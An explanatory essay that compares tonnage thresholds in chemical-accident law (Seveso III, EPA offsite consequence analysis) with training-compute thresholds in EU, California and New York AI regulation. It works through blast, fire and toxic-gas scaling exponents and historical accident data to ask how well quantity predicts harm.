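# Whether hazard scales with quantity: stored chemicals and AI training compute

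## What the two kinds of threshold count, and what follows from crossing them

A quantity threshold is a legal rule that imposes or increases duties once the amount of something passes a stated figure. European law has applied such rules to dangerous chemicals, measured in tonnes, since the 1980s. The European Union, California and New York now also apply them to artificial intelligence, counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers want to prevent deaths, injuries and property damage, and they use the amount as a proxy for that danger because it is easier to measure. How good the proxy is depends on how closely the danger follows the amount.

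### Tonnes on a site

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's guide *Major accident hazards* (2022), the accident prompted the European Community to legislate. A first directive followed in 1982 and a second in 1996. The current law, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually known as Seveso III, aims to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences.

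Annex I determines which sites the directive covers. One part lists hazard categories, such as acute toxicity, explosives, flammable liquids and danger to aquatic life. The other part has 48 entries for named substances. Nearly every entry has two qualifying quantities, the tonnages at which a site becomes subject to lower-tier and upper-tier duties. If a substance appears in both parts, the quantities for the named substance apply.

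| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The chemical thresholds apply to the largest mass present, or likely to be present, at any one time, even if a tank is half empty on the day of an inspection. A site that holds many substances just under their separate limits can still be covered, because the operator must divide each quantity by its qualifying quantity and add up the fractions. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower-tier figure for each, but 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the site is in the lower tier. The upper-tier sum is 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39, so the site is not in the upper tier. Operators do this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental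 hazards.

The directive classifies substances by kind of hazard before it considers their amount, so even a single chemical can have several thresholds. Ammonium nitrate, for example, has four entries. Certain compound fertilisers reach the upper tier at 10,000 tonnes, while reject material that no longer meets the fertiliser specifications reaches it at 50 tonnes.

Every operator in scope must notify the authorities and write a major-accident prevention policy. Under Article 8 of Directive 2012/18/EU, a lower-tier operator may implement that policy by means proportionate to the hazards. Article 10 requires an upper-tier operator to produce a safety report. The report must demonstrate that the policy and a safety management system are working, and that the operator has identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them. An upper-tier operator must also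 draw up an emergency plan for the site, and the authorities must draw up one for the surroundings. Crossing a qualifying quantity obliges someone to examine the particular site closely, including its tanks, pipes and neighbours, but does not prohibit anything.

### Operations in a training run

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters by repeatedly running data through the model. For a language model, the data are split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. FLOP measures total operations rather than operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of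 an NVIDIA A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For the language models in common use a rule of thumb gives the answer closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

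Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the main European threshold of 10^25. Just under 50,000 of those A100 processors could do this much computation in a week at their full rated speed, but real training runs are slower, so the developer would need more processors to finish in that time. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

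The formula covers pre-training, the large first stage on broad data. Developers then do post-training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and whether to count it is disputed. Heim and Koessler argue against counting it because the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training, and because developers, often at different companies, fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep re-measuring. They also estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in one of the largest cases they knew of. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since moved far more compute into reinforcement learning. A recital of the EU's AI Act, however, counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation along with pre-training, and both American statutes count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

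A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it too. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### What the AI thresholds trigger

The European Union has two compute figures, much as Seveso III has two tiers. The lower one comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the rule of thumb, a model with one billion parameters reaches that figure after about 17 trillion tokens. The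 Commission allows exceptions on both sides of the figure. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act sets the higher figure, 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text), a model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Act then classifies it as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". A model below the figure can also qualify if evaluations show such capabilities or the Commission designates it. Providers may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose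 AI models*, 2025).

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 figure, or of expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 10^25 figure may change, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as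 "currently under review".

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts a training run intended to exceed that threshold, is a "frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. A breach can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

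The legislature openly chose the revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, not to measure how dangerous a model is. It conceded in the same bill that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

New York copied most of this. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.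 Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Seveso III has a separate tonnage for each substance or class of substance, while the AI laws have a single number for all general-purpose models, regardless of their training data or what they are good at.

### From quantity to harm

People use "hazard" and "risk" loosely, but the difference matters for thresholds. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, however likely that harm is. Risk is possible harm weighted by its likelihood. Harm is actual injury to people or damage to property. A tank holding ten tonnes of chlorine is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is much greater beside the school. In most years, neither tank causes any harm.

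A capability is anything an AI model can do, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a program. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattack, and it is the nearest thing a model has to a hazard. The AI Act's wording blurs the distinction between hazard and risk, because Article 51 applies the label "systemic risk" based on presumed capabilities, without any estimate of how likely harm is. A chemical safety engineer would call that a presumption about hazard.

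Each threshold makes sense only if a chain of links holds:

- inventory → release → consequence distance → casualties
- training compute → capability → dangerous capability → harm

In the chemical chain, a tank may release everything in it or only a little through a faulty valve. The consequence distance is how far from the release a stated level of harm reaches, measured as blast pressure, heat dose or toxic dose. Casualties then depend on who is within that distance and whether they can take shelter. In the AI chain, more compute has to make a model more capable in general, and general capability has to bring dangerous capability with it. Then somebody has to misuse the model, or the model has to act harmfully by itself, and defences have to fail. California's statute defines the "catastrophic risk" at the end of this chain as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than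 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The chlorine in a tank is itself what poisons people, whereas the operations in a training run are over by the time anyone uses the model. Training compute is therefore less like the mass of the chlorine than like the electricity a factory used to make it. An inspector could reliably estimate a factory's output from its electricity use only if every factory needed about the same amount per tonne. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, accept this weakness. They call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, and they recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

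To say that danger "scales with" quantity can mean several things. The precise version is a power law:

effect ∝ quantity^a

The power a is the scaling exponent. If a = 1, ten times the quantity gives ten times the effect. If a = 1/3, ten times the quantity gives only about 2.15 times the effect (10^(1/3)), and it takes a thousand times the quantity to get ten times the effect. If a = 0, the quantity makes no difference.

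Exponents multiply along a chain, so an exponent below 1 at any step lowers the exponent for the whole chain. If consequence distance grows with the amount released at a = 1/3, the area within that distance grows at a = 2/3. If people live evenly spread around the site, a release ten times as large then causes about 4.6 times the casualties. If the amount released in turn grows only as the square root of the inventory, the exponent for the whole chain is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and ten times the inventory means 2.15 times the casualties.

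A power law needs natural units, which distances and deaths have but capability lacks. A test score stops at 100%, and going from 40% to 80% does not make a model twice as capable in any sense that carries over to another test. So people who say capability scales with compute often mean only that models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

Even a well-measured exponent gives only the average trend across sites. Suppose that sites with the same tonnage differ a hundredfold in the casualties an accident would cause, because of wind, layout and neighbours. At a = 1/3, a site that holds ten times as much as another has expected casualties only 2.15 times as high, so an inspector can infer very little from tonnage about which of the two is worse.

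## How the reach of a chemical accident grows with the amount released

A chemical accident can hurt people at a distance through blast, heat or poisonous gas. Engineers calculate how far each of these harms reaches using formulas in which the distance grows as a power of the amount released. The exponent is 1/3 for blast, somewhat higher for the heat of a fireball, and around 1/2 for many releases of toxic gas.

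The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that handle more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances to estimate how far an accident could reach. The EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) gives a simple method, and its technical appendices, *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999), contain the equations and constants. The method calculates the distance to an "endpoint", a level of pressure, heat or concentration below which serious injury is unlikely. The worst-case assumptions are cautious and usually overstate this distance, but the results show how it changes with quantity.

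### Blast

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Overpressure is the amount by which the pressure in that wave exceeds normal air pressure. Early in the twentieth century Bertram Hopkinson in Britain and Carl Cranz in Germany independently found the rule that engineers still use to scale it:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

The "scaled distance" Z is R/W^(1/3), where R is the distance from the explosion and W is the mass of explosive. Two explosions of the same type produce the same peak overpressure at the same Z. Doubling a charge's length, width and height multiplies its mass by eight, and the blast wave then has the same peak overpressure at twice the distance. The distance at which an explosion produces a given peak overpressure therefore grows as the cube root of the mass.

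For a cloud of flammable vapour, the EPA first works out how much TNT would release the same energy, then applies the cube root:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H_fuel / H_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres to an overpressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi), about 7% of normal air pressure. That is enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses, and the flying glass and debris can cause serious injuries. W is the mass of fuel in kilograms. H_fuel is the heat the fuel gives off when it burns, which for propane is 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram, and H_TNT, the corresponding figure for TNT, is 4,680. The 0.1 is the "yield factor", an assumption that 10% of the fuel's energy goes into the blast. The 17 is the scaled distance for 1 psi.

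For 10 tonnes of propane, the expression in brackets equals 0.1 × 10,000 × 9.9 = 9,900 kg of TNT. Its cube root is 21.5, and multiplying that by 17 gives a distance of 365 metres.

| | 10 tonnes of propane | 100 tonnes of propane | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent mass of TNT | 9.9 tonnes | 99 tonnes | 10 |
| Distance to 1 psi | 365 m | 786 m | 2.15 |
| Area within that distance | 0.42 km² | 1.94 km² | 4.6 |
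| Area per tonne of propane | 4.2 hectares | 1.9 hectares | 0.46 |

An explosion of ten times as much propane therefore reaches only 2.15 times as far and affects less than half as much land per tonne. Ten 10-tonne explosions, far enough apart not to overlap, would affect 4.2 km² in total, more than twice as much as one 100-tonne explosion. But only the 100-tonne explosion would reach a house 500 metres from its tank.

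The yield factor is the weakest part of this calculation. Reported values range from a fraction of one percent to tens of percent, with most major vapour cloud explosions between 1% and 10%. Raising the yield from 1% to 10% has the same effect on distance as multiplying the amount of propane by ten. The State of New Jersey leaves the yield as a variable in its version of the equation for reactive chemicals. The method also leaves out site layout, although a cloud that burns among closely packed pipes can produce a much stronger blast than the same cloud over an open field. The EPA chose this method because it is simple and widely used.

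### Fire

If a fire heats a tank of pressurised liquefied gas, the tank may burst. Much of the liquid then boils at once, catches light and rises as a fireball. Engineers call this a BLEVE, for "boiling liquid, expanding vapour explosion". In the usual formulas, M is the mass of fuel in kilograms:

- diameter in metres = 5.8 × M^(1/3)
- duration in seconds = 0.45 × M^(1/3) below 30 tonnes, or 2.6 × M^(1/6) above 30 tonnes

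Ten tonnes of propane make a fireball about 125 metres across that lasts about 10 seconds, while a hundred tonnes make one about 270 metres across that lasts about 18 seconds. The diameter grows as the cube root of the mass because the burning gas fills a volume.

People can suffer burns well outside the fireball, and how badly depends on both the intensity of the heat and how long it lasts. The EPA uses a thermal dose:

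dose = t × q^(4/3)

Here t is the exposure in seconds and q is the heat arriving on each square metre. The endpoint is the dose a person would get from 5 kilowatts per square metre for 40 seconds, which can cause second-degree burns. In the agency's fireball model, q is proportional to M^0.67 / L², where L is the distance from the centre of the fireball. Holding the dose fixed and solving for L gives:

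L ∝ M^0.335 × t^0.375

The first factor, M^0.335, is close to the cube root of the mass. The second, t^0.375, accounts for larger fireballs burning longer. Below 30 tonnes, t grows as M^(1/3), so the overall exponent is 0.335 + 0.125 = 0.46. Above 30 tonnes, t grows only as M^(1/6), and the exponent is 0.40. With the agency's values for propane, the burn distance is about 330 metres for 10 tonnes and 890 metres for 100 tonnes. The tenfold increase in mass therefore multiplies the distance by 2.7 and the area by more than seven. These figures assume that people stay exposed for the whole life of the fireball, so they overstate the harm to anyone who can take cover.

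For a pool of burning liquid, the distance to a given intensity of heat grows as the square root of the pool's area. On flat open ground a spill spreads into a thin layer, so its area is proportional to its mass, and the exponent relating distance to mass is 1/2. Many tanks stand inside a bund, a low wall that holds any spill. Once the liquid covers the floor of the bund, more liquid only makes the pool deeper. The fire lasts longer but its heat reaches no further, so the exponent is zero until the bund overflows.

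### Toxic gas

A toxic gas is dangerous until enough air has mixed with it. The standard description of that mixing, for a steady release of gas about as heavy as air, is the Gaussian plume equation:

C = Q / (2π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−y² / 2σ_y²) × [exp(−(z−h)² / 2σ_z²) + exp(−(z+h)² / 2σ_z²)]

C is the concentration at a point a distance x downwind, y to the side and z above the ground. Q is the release rate, u the wind speed and h the height of the release. The plume is densest along its centre line and thins towards the edges in the shape of a bell curve. σ_y and σ_z are the widths of that curve sideways and upwards, and both increase with x. The last exponential accounts for gas that would have spread below ground level but stays in the air.

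For a release at ground level, and a person standing directly downwind, y, z and h are all zero. Each exponential is then 1, and the equation shrinks to:

C = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z)

Now suppose σ_y grows as x^p and σ_z as x^q. The concentration then falls as 1/x^(p+q), and the distance at which it reaches a fixed level obeys:

x ∝ Q^(1/(p+q))

If the plume widens in proportion to distance both sideways and upwards, p and q are both 1 and the exponent is 1/2. On a calm, clear night the air near the ground mixes less vertically, so σ_z grows more slowly. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1/1.4, or 0.71. Still air lengthens the plume and makes its length more sensitive to the release rate. The EPA assumes such weather for its worst case, with a wind of only 1.5 metres per second.

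The EPA's distance tables show the effect and how strongly it depends on the length of the release. For hour-long releases over open country, extending the distance from 1.2 miles to 12 miles (from 2 km to 19 km) takes about 22 times the release rate, an exponent of 0.75. For ten-minute releases, the same extension takes about 107 times the rate, an exponent of 0.49. A ten-minute release starts as a cloud about 900 metres long and takes three and a half hours to drift 19 km. As it drifts, it mixes with clean air at its front and back as well as at its sides and top, so the EPA adds a third width, σ_x, along the wind. With three widths growing instead of two, the concentration falls faster with distance and the exponent is lower.

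Many of the most important industrial gases are heavier than air, at least when first released. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air. Ammonia is lighter than air, but a burst pressurised tank releases a cold mixture of vapour and droplets that can sink like a heavy gas. The plume equation fails for such clouds. A heavy cloud slumps under its own weight and becomes low and wide. It may spread some way upwind, and it flows downhill into hollows. Its density also slows mixing with the air above. Once it is diluted enough, it drifts like an ordinary plume.

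No single formula like the one above covers all these stages, so engineers use computer models that track the cloud's mass, momentum and energy. The EPA used one called SLAB, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for its heavy-gas tables. In those tables, a ten-minute release over open country at 100 pounds per minute reaches 1.3 miles before its concentration falls to 0.1 milligrams per litre. At 10,000 pounds per minute it reaches 9.3 miles, which gives an exponent of 0.43. The exponent for an hour-long release is 0.49. The reach of a heavy gas in these tables therefore grows more slowly with quantity than that of the long, thin plume a neutral gas forms on a still night.

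### Ten and a hundred tonnes of chlorine

For a worst case, the EPA tells companies to assume that all the toxic gas in a tank escapes over ten minutes. Ten tonnes of chlorine would escape at 1 tonne per minute, and 100 tonnes at 10 tonnes per minute. The endpoint for chlorine is 0.0087 milligrams per litre, or 3 parts per million, which nearly everyone should be able to breathe for up to an hour without lasting or serious harm.

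In the agency's chlorine table, the distance in a built-up area is 4.4 miles (7 km) for the 10-tonne tank and 14 miles (23 km) for the 100-tonne tank. Ten times the chlorine therefore reaches 3.2 times as far, which means distance grows as quantity to the power 0.50, and the circle within that distance has ten times the area. Over open country, the distance is 9.3 miles (15 km) for 10 tonnes and beyond the table's limit of 25 miles (40 km) for 100 tonnes. A real release would cover only a strip of the circle, because the wind carries a cloud in one direction.

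| Effect | Scaling exponent for distance | Distance for ten times the quantity | Area for ten times the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 0.33 | 2.15 times | 4.6 times |
| Burns from a fireball, over 30 tonnes | 0.40 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Burns from a fireball, under 30 tonnes | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 8 times |
| Chlorine, ten-minute release | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Neutral gas, hour-long release, still night | 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times |

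The exponent for area is twice the exponent for distance, so the affected area grows in proportion to the amount released when the distance exponent is 1/2. When it is lower, as it is for explosions, each extra tonne affects less land than the one before, and a tonne matters less on a large site than on a small one. This may not hold for toxic gas. For chlorine, the area per tonne stays about the same, and for a long release of a neutral gas on a still night, it rises.

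The distances are harder to compare than the exponents because the endpoints represent different levels of harm. A blast of 1 psi can wreck part of a house, while 3 parts per million of chlorine should make almost no one ill. The 23 km figure therefore does not mean that people would die 23 km away. A toxic gas also has to become much more dilute than a flammable one to reach its endpoint. Propane stops being flammable below about 36 milligrams per litre, roughly 4,000 times the chlorine endpoint.

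The substance released can matter as much as a large change in tonnage. In the plume equation, halving the harmful concentration lengthens the distance as much as doubling the release rate. The EPA endpoint concentration for ammonia is 16 times that for chlorine. At a release rate of 1,000 pounds per minute over open country, pressurised ammonia falls to its endpoint concentration at 1.8 miles and chlorine at 6.6 miles.

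Models agree less well on absolute distances. For a release of 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide over open country, the distance to the endpoint is 3.6 miles in the EPA's tables. It is 2.2 miles in ALOHA, a computer model the EPA developed with the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, and 2.7 miles in the World Bank's WHAZAN. For a spill of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid, the distances are 2.9, 1.3 and 1.0 miles, in the same order. Even within the EPA's own guidance, 1,000 pounds of chlorine per minute over open country reaches 6.6 miles in the chlorine table but about 14 miles in the general table for heavy gases. The EPA calls distances beyond six to ten miles very uncertain, because wind and weather rarely stay constant that far and there are almost no measurements to check the distances against. The result for 100 tonnes of chlorine lies in that range.

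### Why inventory is not release

All these calculations use the amount released or the rate of release. Legal thresholds such as those in the Seveso Directive are based instead on the amount on the site, and an accident rarely releases all of it.

Much of the difference comes from keeping a substance in separate vessels. The EPA bases its worst case on the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe. A site with ten 10-tonne chlorine tanks therefore has the same worst-case distance as a site with one, so the exponent relating distance to inventory is zero. Under Seveso's rules, the ten tanks count as 100 tonnes. There is some reason to count them together, because a leak is more likely with ten tanks than with one, and a fire at one tank can burst its neighbours.

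The size of the hole sets the release rate unless the vessel fails completely. For gas that escapes from the top of a pressurised tank, the EPA uses this equation:

release rate = hole area × tank pressure × gas factor / √temperature

The gas factor depends on the substance, and the formula does not include the amount in the tank. At 25 °C, chlorine would escape through a one-square-inch hole at about 86 kg per minute. At that rate, a 10-tonne tank would take about two hours to empty and a 100-tonne tank about 19 hours, though in practice the flow would slow as the remaining liquid cooled. In a built-up area and the same worst-case weather, the cloud from either tank would reach about 2 km (1.3 miles). If the tanks emptied in ten minutes, the clouds would reach 7 km and 23 km respectively.

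The position of the hole also matters. If it is below the liquid level, liquid chlorine escapes and turns to vapour and spray outside. The agency's formula for that case gives about 1.4 tonnes per minute through the same square inch, some 16 times the rate from a hole above the liquid. The 10-tonne tank would empty in about seven minutes, faster than in the official worst case, and the 100-tonne tank in a little over an hour. Larger tanks mostly make such leaks last longer. A longer leak gives the wind time to change and exposes people for longer, but it also gives workers time to close a valve and neighbours time to leave.

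For this reason, companies must also analyse "alternative scenarios" that are more likely than the worst case, such as a split transfer hose, a leaking joint or an overfilled tank. The amount released then depends largely on how quickly someone or something stops the flow.

Pressure and temperature determine how much of a spilled substance gets into the air immediately. Propane stored under pressure at 25 °C is far above its boiling point of −42 °C. When it escapes, about 38% turns to vapour immediately, and the EPA doubles that share to allow for spray. With 76% of the propane in the cloud and the agency's less cautious yield of 3%, the blast distance for a 10-tonne tank falls from 365 to about 220 metres. Butane boils at a higher temperature, so only about 15% of it turns to vapour immediately.

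Refrigerated storage can make a bigger difference. The EPA gives an example of 50,000 pounds (23 tonnes) of chlorine, kept liquid by refrigeration alone, in a tank above a bund of 275 square feet. If the chlorine spills, it collects in the bund and boils off at 73 pounds per minute. The EPA assumes the same mass stored under pressure would escape in ten minutes, at 5,000 pounds per minute. In a built-up area, the release would reach about 0.8 miles from refrigerated storage and 7 miles from pressurized storage. The evaporation rate depends on the pool's surface area, so adding more chlorine to the refrigerated tank would not raise it unless the bund overflowed.

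The range is even wider for bromine, a toxic liquid at room temperature. The agency's equations give the following results for 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) in a built-up area.

| Where the bromine spills | Vapour released per minute | Distance to the toxic endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Open flat ground | 148 kg | 11 miles (18 km) |
| A bund 10 feet square | 4.6 kg | 1.8 miles (3 km) |
| A closed shed 10 feet square | 0.46 kg | 0.4 miles (0.6 km) |

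The distance varies almost thirtyfold across the rows, even though the mass is the same in each. With an exponent of 1/2, the quantity would have to change several hundredfold to change the distance that much. Warm weather increases the distance, because the bromine in the bund evaporates one and a half times as fast at 35 °C as at 25 °C.

Even for a single tank, the worst-case amount depends partly on how regulators define it. The EPA lets a company account for a written rule that limits how full the tank may be, so the worst-case release can be smaller than the tank's capacity. New Jersey does not allow this for reactive chemicals.

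### The Dutch selection number

A large chemical site may have hundreds of installations, and a full risk analysis of each would take too long. Dutch guidelines offer a quick way to choose which ones to study. They appear in *Guidelines for Quantitative Risk Assessment*, which the Netherlands' Committee for the Prevention of Disasters published in 1999 as CPR 18E and which engineers know as the "Purple Book". The method starts with an "indication number":

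A = Q × O1 × O2 × O3 / G

Q is the quantity in the installation in kilograms, and G is a limit for the substance. For flammable substances G is 10,000 kg. For toxic ones it depends on how poisonous the substance is and whether it is a gas, liquid or solid. For explosives, it is the mass with the energy of one tonne of TNT. The other factors adjust for conditions:

- O1 is 1 for process equipment and 0.1 for storage.
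- O2 is 1 outdoors and 0.1 inside an enclosure. A suitable bund can also earn the lower figure if the liquid is not too hot.
- O3 reflects how readily the substance gets into the air. It runs from 0.1 for a solid to 10 for a gas or a liquid under high vapour pressure.

Together, these three factors can change A by a factor of 10,000 for the same mass. Moving a substance from outdoor process equipment to indoor storage lowers A as much as removing 99% of the substance.

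The analyst then divides by a power of the distance L, in metres, from the installation to a point on the site boundary or to the nearest housing. L is at least 100 metres. The result is the selection number S:

- toxic substances: S = A × (100 / L)²
- flammable or explosive substances: S = A × (100 / L)³

An installation gets a full analysis if S is above 1 at the nearest housing, or if S at a point on the boundary is above 1 and more than half the highest value for any installation at that point.

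Setting S to 1 and solving for L gives L = 100 × A^(1/2) for toxic substances and L = 100 × A^(1/3) for flammable or explosive ones. If A rises from 10 to 100, the distance at which an installation still matters grows from 316 to 1,000 metres for a toxic substance and from 215 to 464 metres for a flammable one. The exponents 1/2 and 1/3 are also those of the EPA's chlorine table and its blast equation, respectively.

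A qualifying quantity in the Seveso Directive plays a role similar to that of G. These quantities do not depend on the conditions that O1, O2 and O3 describe, apart from a few cases such as flammable liquids kept above their boiling point. They are also the same whether the nearest house is 100 metres or 5 kilometres away.

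## How well quantity has predicted real chemical accidents

The exponents for blast, fire and toxic gas come mostly from models, and they only relate the size of a release to the distance it reaches. Accident records show how well tonnage predicts casualties. In those records, plants with more chemicals have more accidents, and bigger releases kill more people on average. But outcomes vary so much around these averages that tonnage is a poor guide to how any one accident will turn out.

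### Accident rates at American plants

Plants under the EPA's Risk Management Program must report their accidents from the previous five years. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first filings, which 15,145 plants made in 1999 and 2000. Of these plants, 1,173 (7.7%) reported at least one accident, for a total of 1,896.

To compare plants that hold different chemicals, the researchers used a "total hazard measure":

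H = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest inventory / threshold)

The EPA sets the threshold for each chemical, with lower thresholds for more dangerous ones. A plant with one chemical at exactly its threshold scores 0, and each doubling of the quantity adds 1. A plant with one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so does a plant with five chemicals, each at twice its threshold.

Plants scoring below 5 had a less than 4% chance of an accident in five years. The chance was about 40% for scores between 50 and 150 and approached 100% for scores between 300 and 400, though few plants scored that high. Over the same ranges, the chance of a worker being injured rose from 3–4% to about 30%, and then to 50–60%.

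A plant's score on this measure depends on how many chemicals it holds as well as how much of each. To score 50, a plant with a single chemical would need 2^50 times the threshold quantity, about a million billion times, while a plant with ten chemicals would need 32 times the threshold for each. Plants with high scores therefore have many chemicals, and such plants also tend to have more pipes, pumps and people. The chance of an accident rose with staff numbers too, from under 3% at plants with fewer than 10 employees to nearly 30% at those with 1,000. The filings show that large, complicated plants have more accidents, but not how much of the difference is due to tonnage.

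Among plants whose parent companies published accounts, the risk of injury was also 12% higher for each doubling of the parent's debt-to-equity ratio, after adjustment for the plant's size and hazard measure.

Kleindorfer and colleagues used a second round of filings, from 2004 and 2005, to follow 10,446 plants over time. The plants' average hazard measure rose significantly, but their accident rate fell. Most of the fall was in accidents that injured workers, and accidents with off-site effects did not become rarer. Better safety management or changes in what managers chose to report may explain the fall.

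The filings are least informative about the disasters that thresholds are meant to prevent. The first round recorded 32 deaths among workers and none among the public, too few for a statistical analysis of what makes an accident deadly. One accident, a 1995 leak from a railway tank car at a chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana, accounted for 4,624 of the 6,057 people who received medical treatment without being admitted to hospital.

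### Deaths per tonne

V. C. Marshall, a British safety engineer, calculated a "mortality index" by dividing the deaths in past accidents by the tonnes involved. Marshall (1982), *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards*, gives an index of about 0.3 deaths per tonne for chlorine and about 0.02 for pressurised ammonia. The data covered only 17 major leaks of chlorine and 11 of ammonia.

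Chlorine is about 200 times as toxic as ammonia in laboratory measurements, but by these figures it had killed only 15 times as many people per tonne. The number of lethal doses in a tank predicts deaths even less well. By Marshall's estimate, a tonne of chlorine could theoretically kill 3.5 million people if each received a dose with an even chance of being fatal. In accidents, it took about three tonnes to kill one person, because almost all the gas blew away without anyone breathing it.

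Chlorine killed far more people per tonne when it was used as a weapon. In April 1915 the German army released 166 tonnes of it against unprotected troops at Ypres in Belgium. Marshall puts the deaths at about 5,000, or 30 per tonne, a hundred times the rate in peacetime accidents. Many historians think the number was nearer 1,000, but even that would be 6 per tonne, about 20 times the accident rate. The attackers had waited for a suitable wind, and the trenches in front of them were full of men.

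Marshall also used the record to check theoretical estimates of risk. If each of the world's roughly 1,000 large chlorine installations had 4,000 neighbours within a kilometre, and each neighbour had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from a release, four members of the public would die each year. Factory releases actually killed 107 people in 60 years, perhaps 90% of them employees. That is about one member of the public every six years, so the assumed risk was more than 20 times too high.

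Deaths per tonne stay constant if deaths rise in proportion to the amount released, and fall if each extra tonne does less harm than the one before. *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities* (Najjar, 2007), a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, reports that Marshall found deaths per tonne roughly constant for toxic gases. This agrees with the EPA's chlorine table, in which the affected area grows in proportion to the release, although the accidents are too few to confirm the scaling exponent.

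For fires and explosions, Najjar collected 512 accidents from 1911 to 2000, but could find the mass of the chemical for only 101 of them. Grouped by size, they look like this:

| Mass involved (tonnes) | Accidents | Average deaths per accident | Deaths per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.4 | 16 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 to 14 | 29 | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| 14 to 144 | 41 | 19 | 0.39 |
| 144 to 4,530 | 9 | 17 | 0.019 |
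| Over 4,530 | 6 | 128 | 0.004 |

Najjar divided the accidents into narrower size classes and fitted a power law to their averages:

deaths per tonne = 2.22 × mass^(−0.68)

Multiplying both sides by the mass gives deaths = 2.22 × mass^0.32, so ten times the mass goes with about 2.1 times the deaths. The blast equation implies about 4.6 times the deaths for the same increase, if people live evenly spread around the site.

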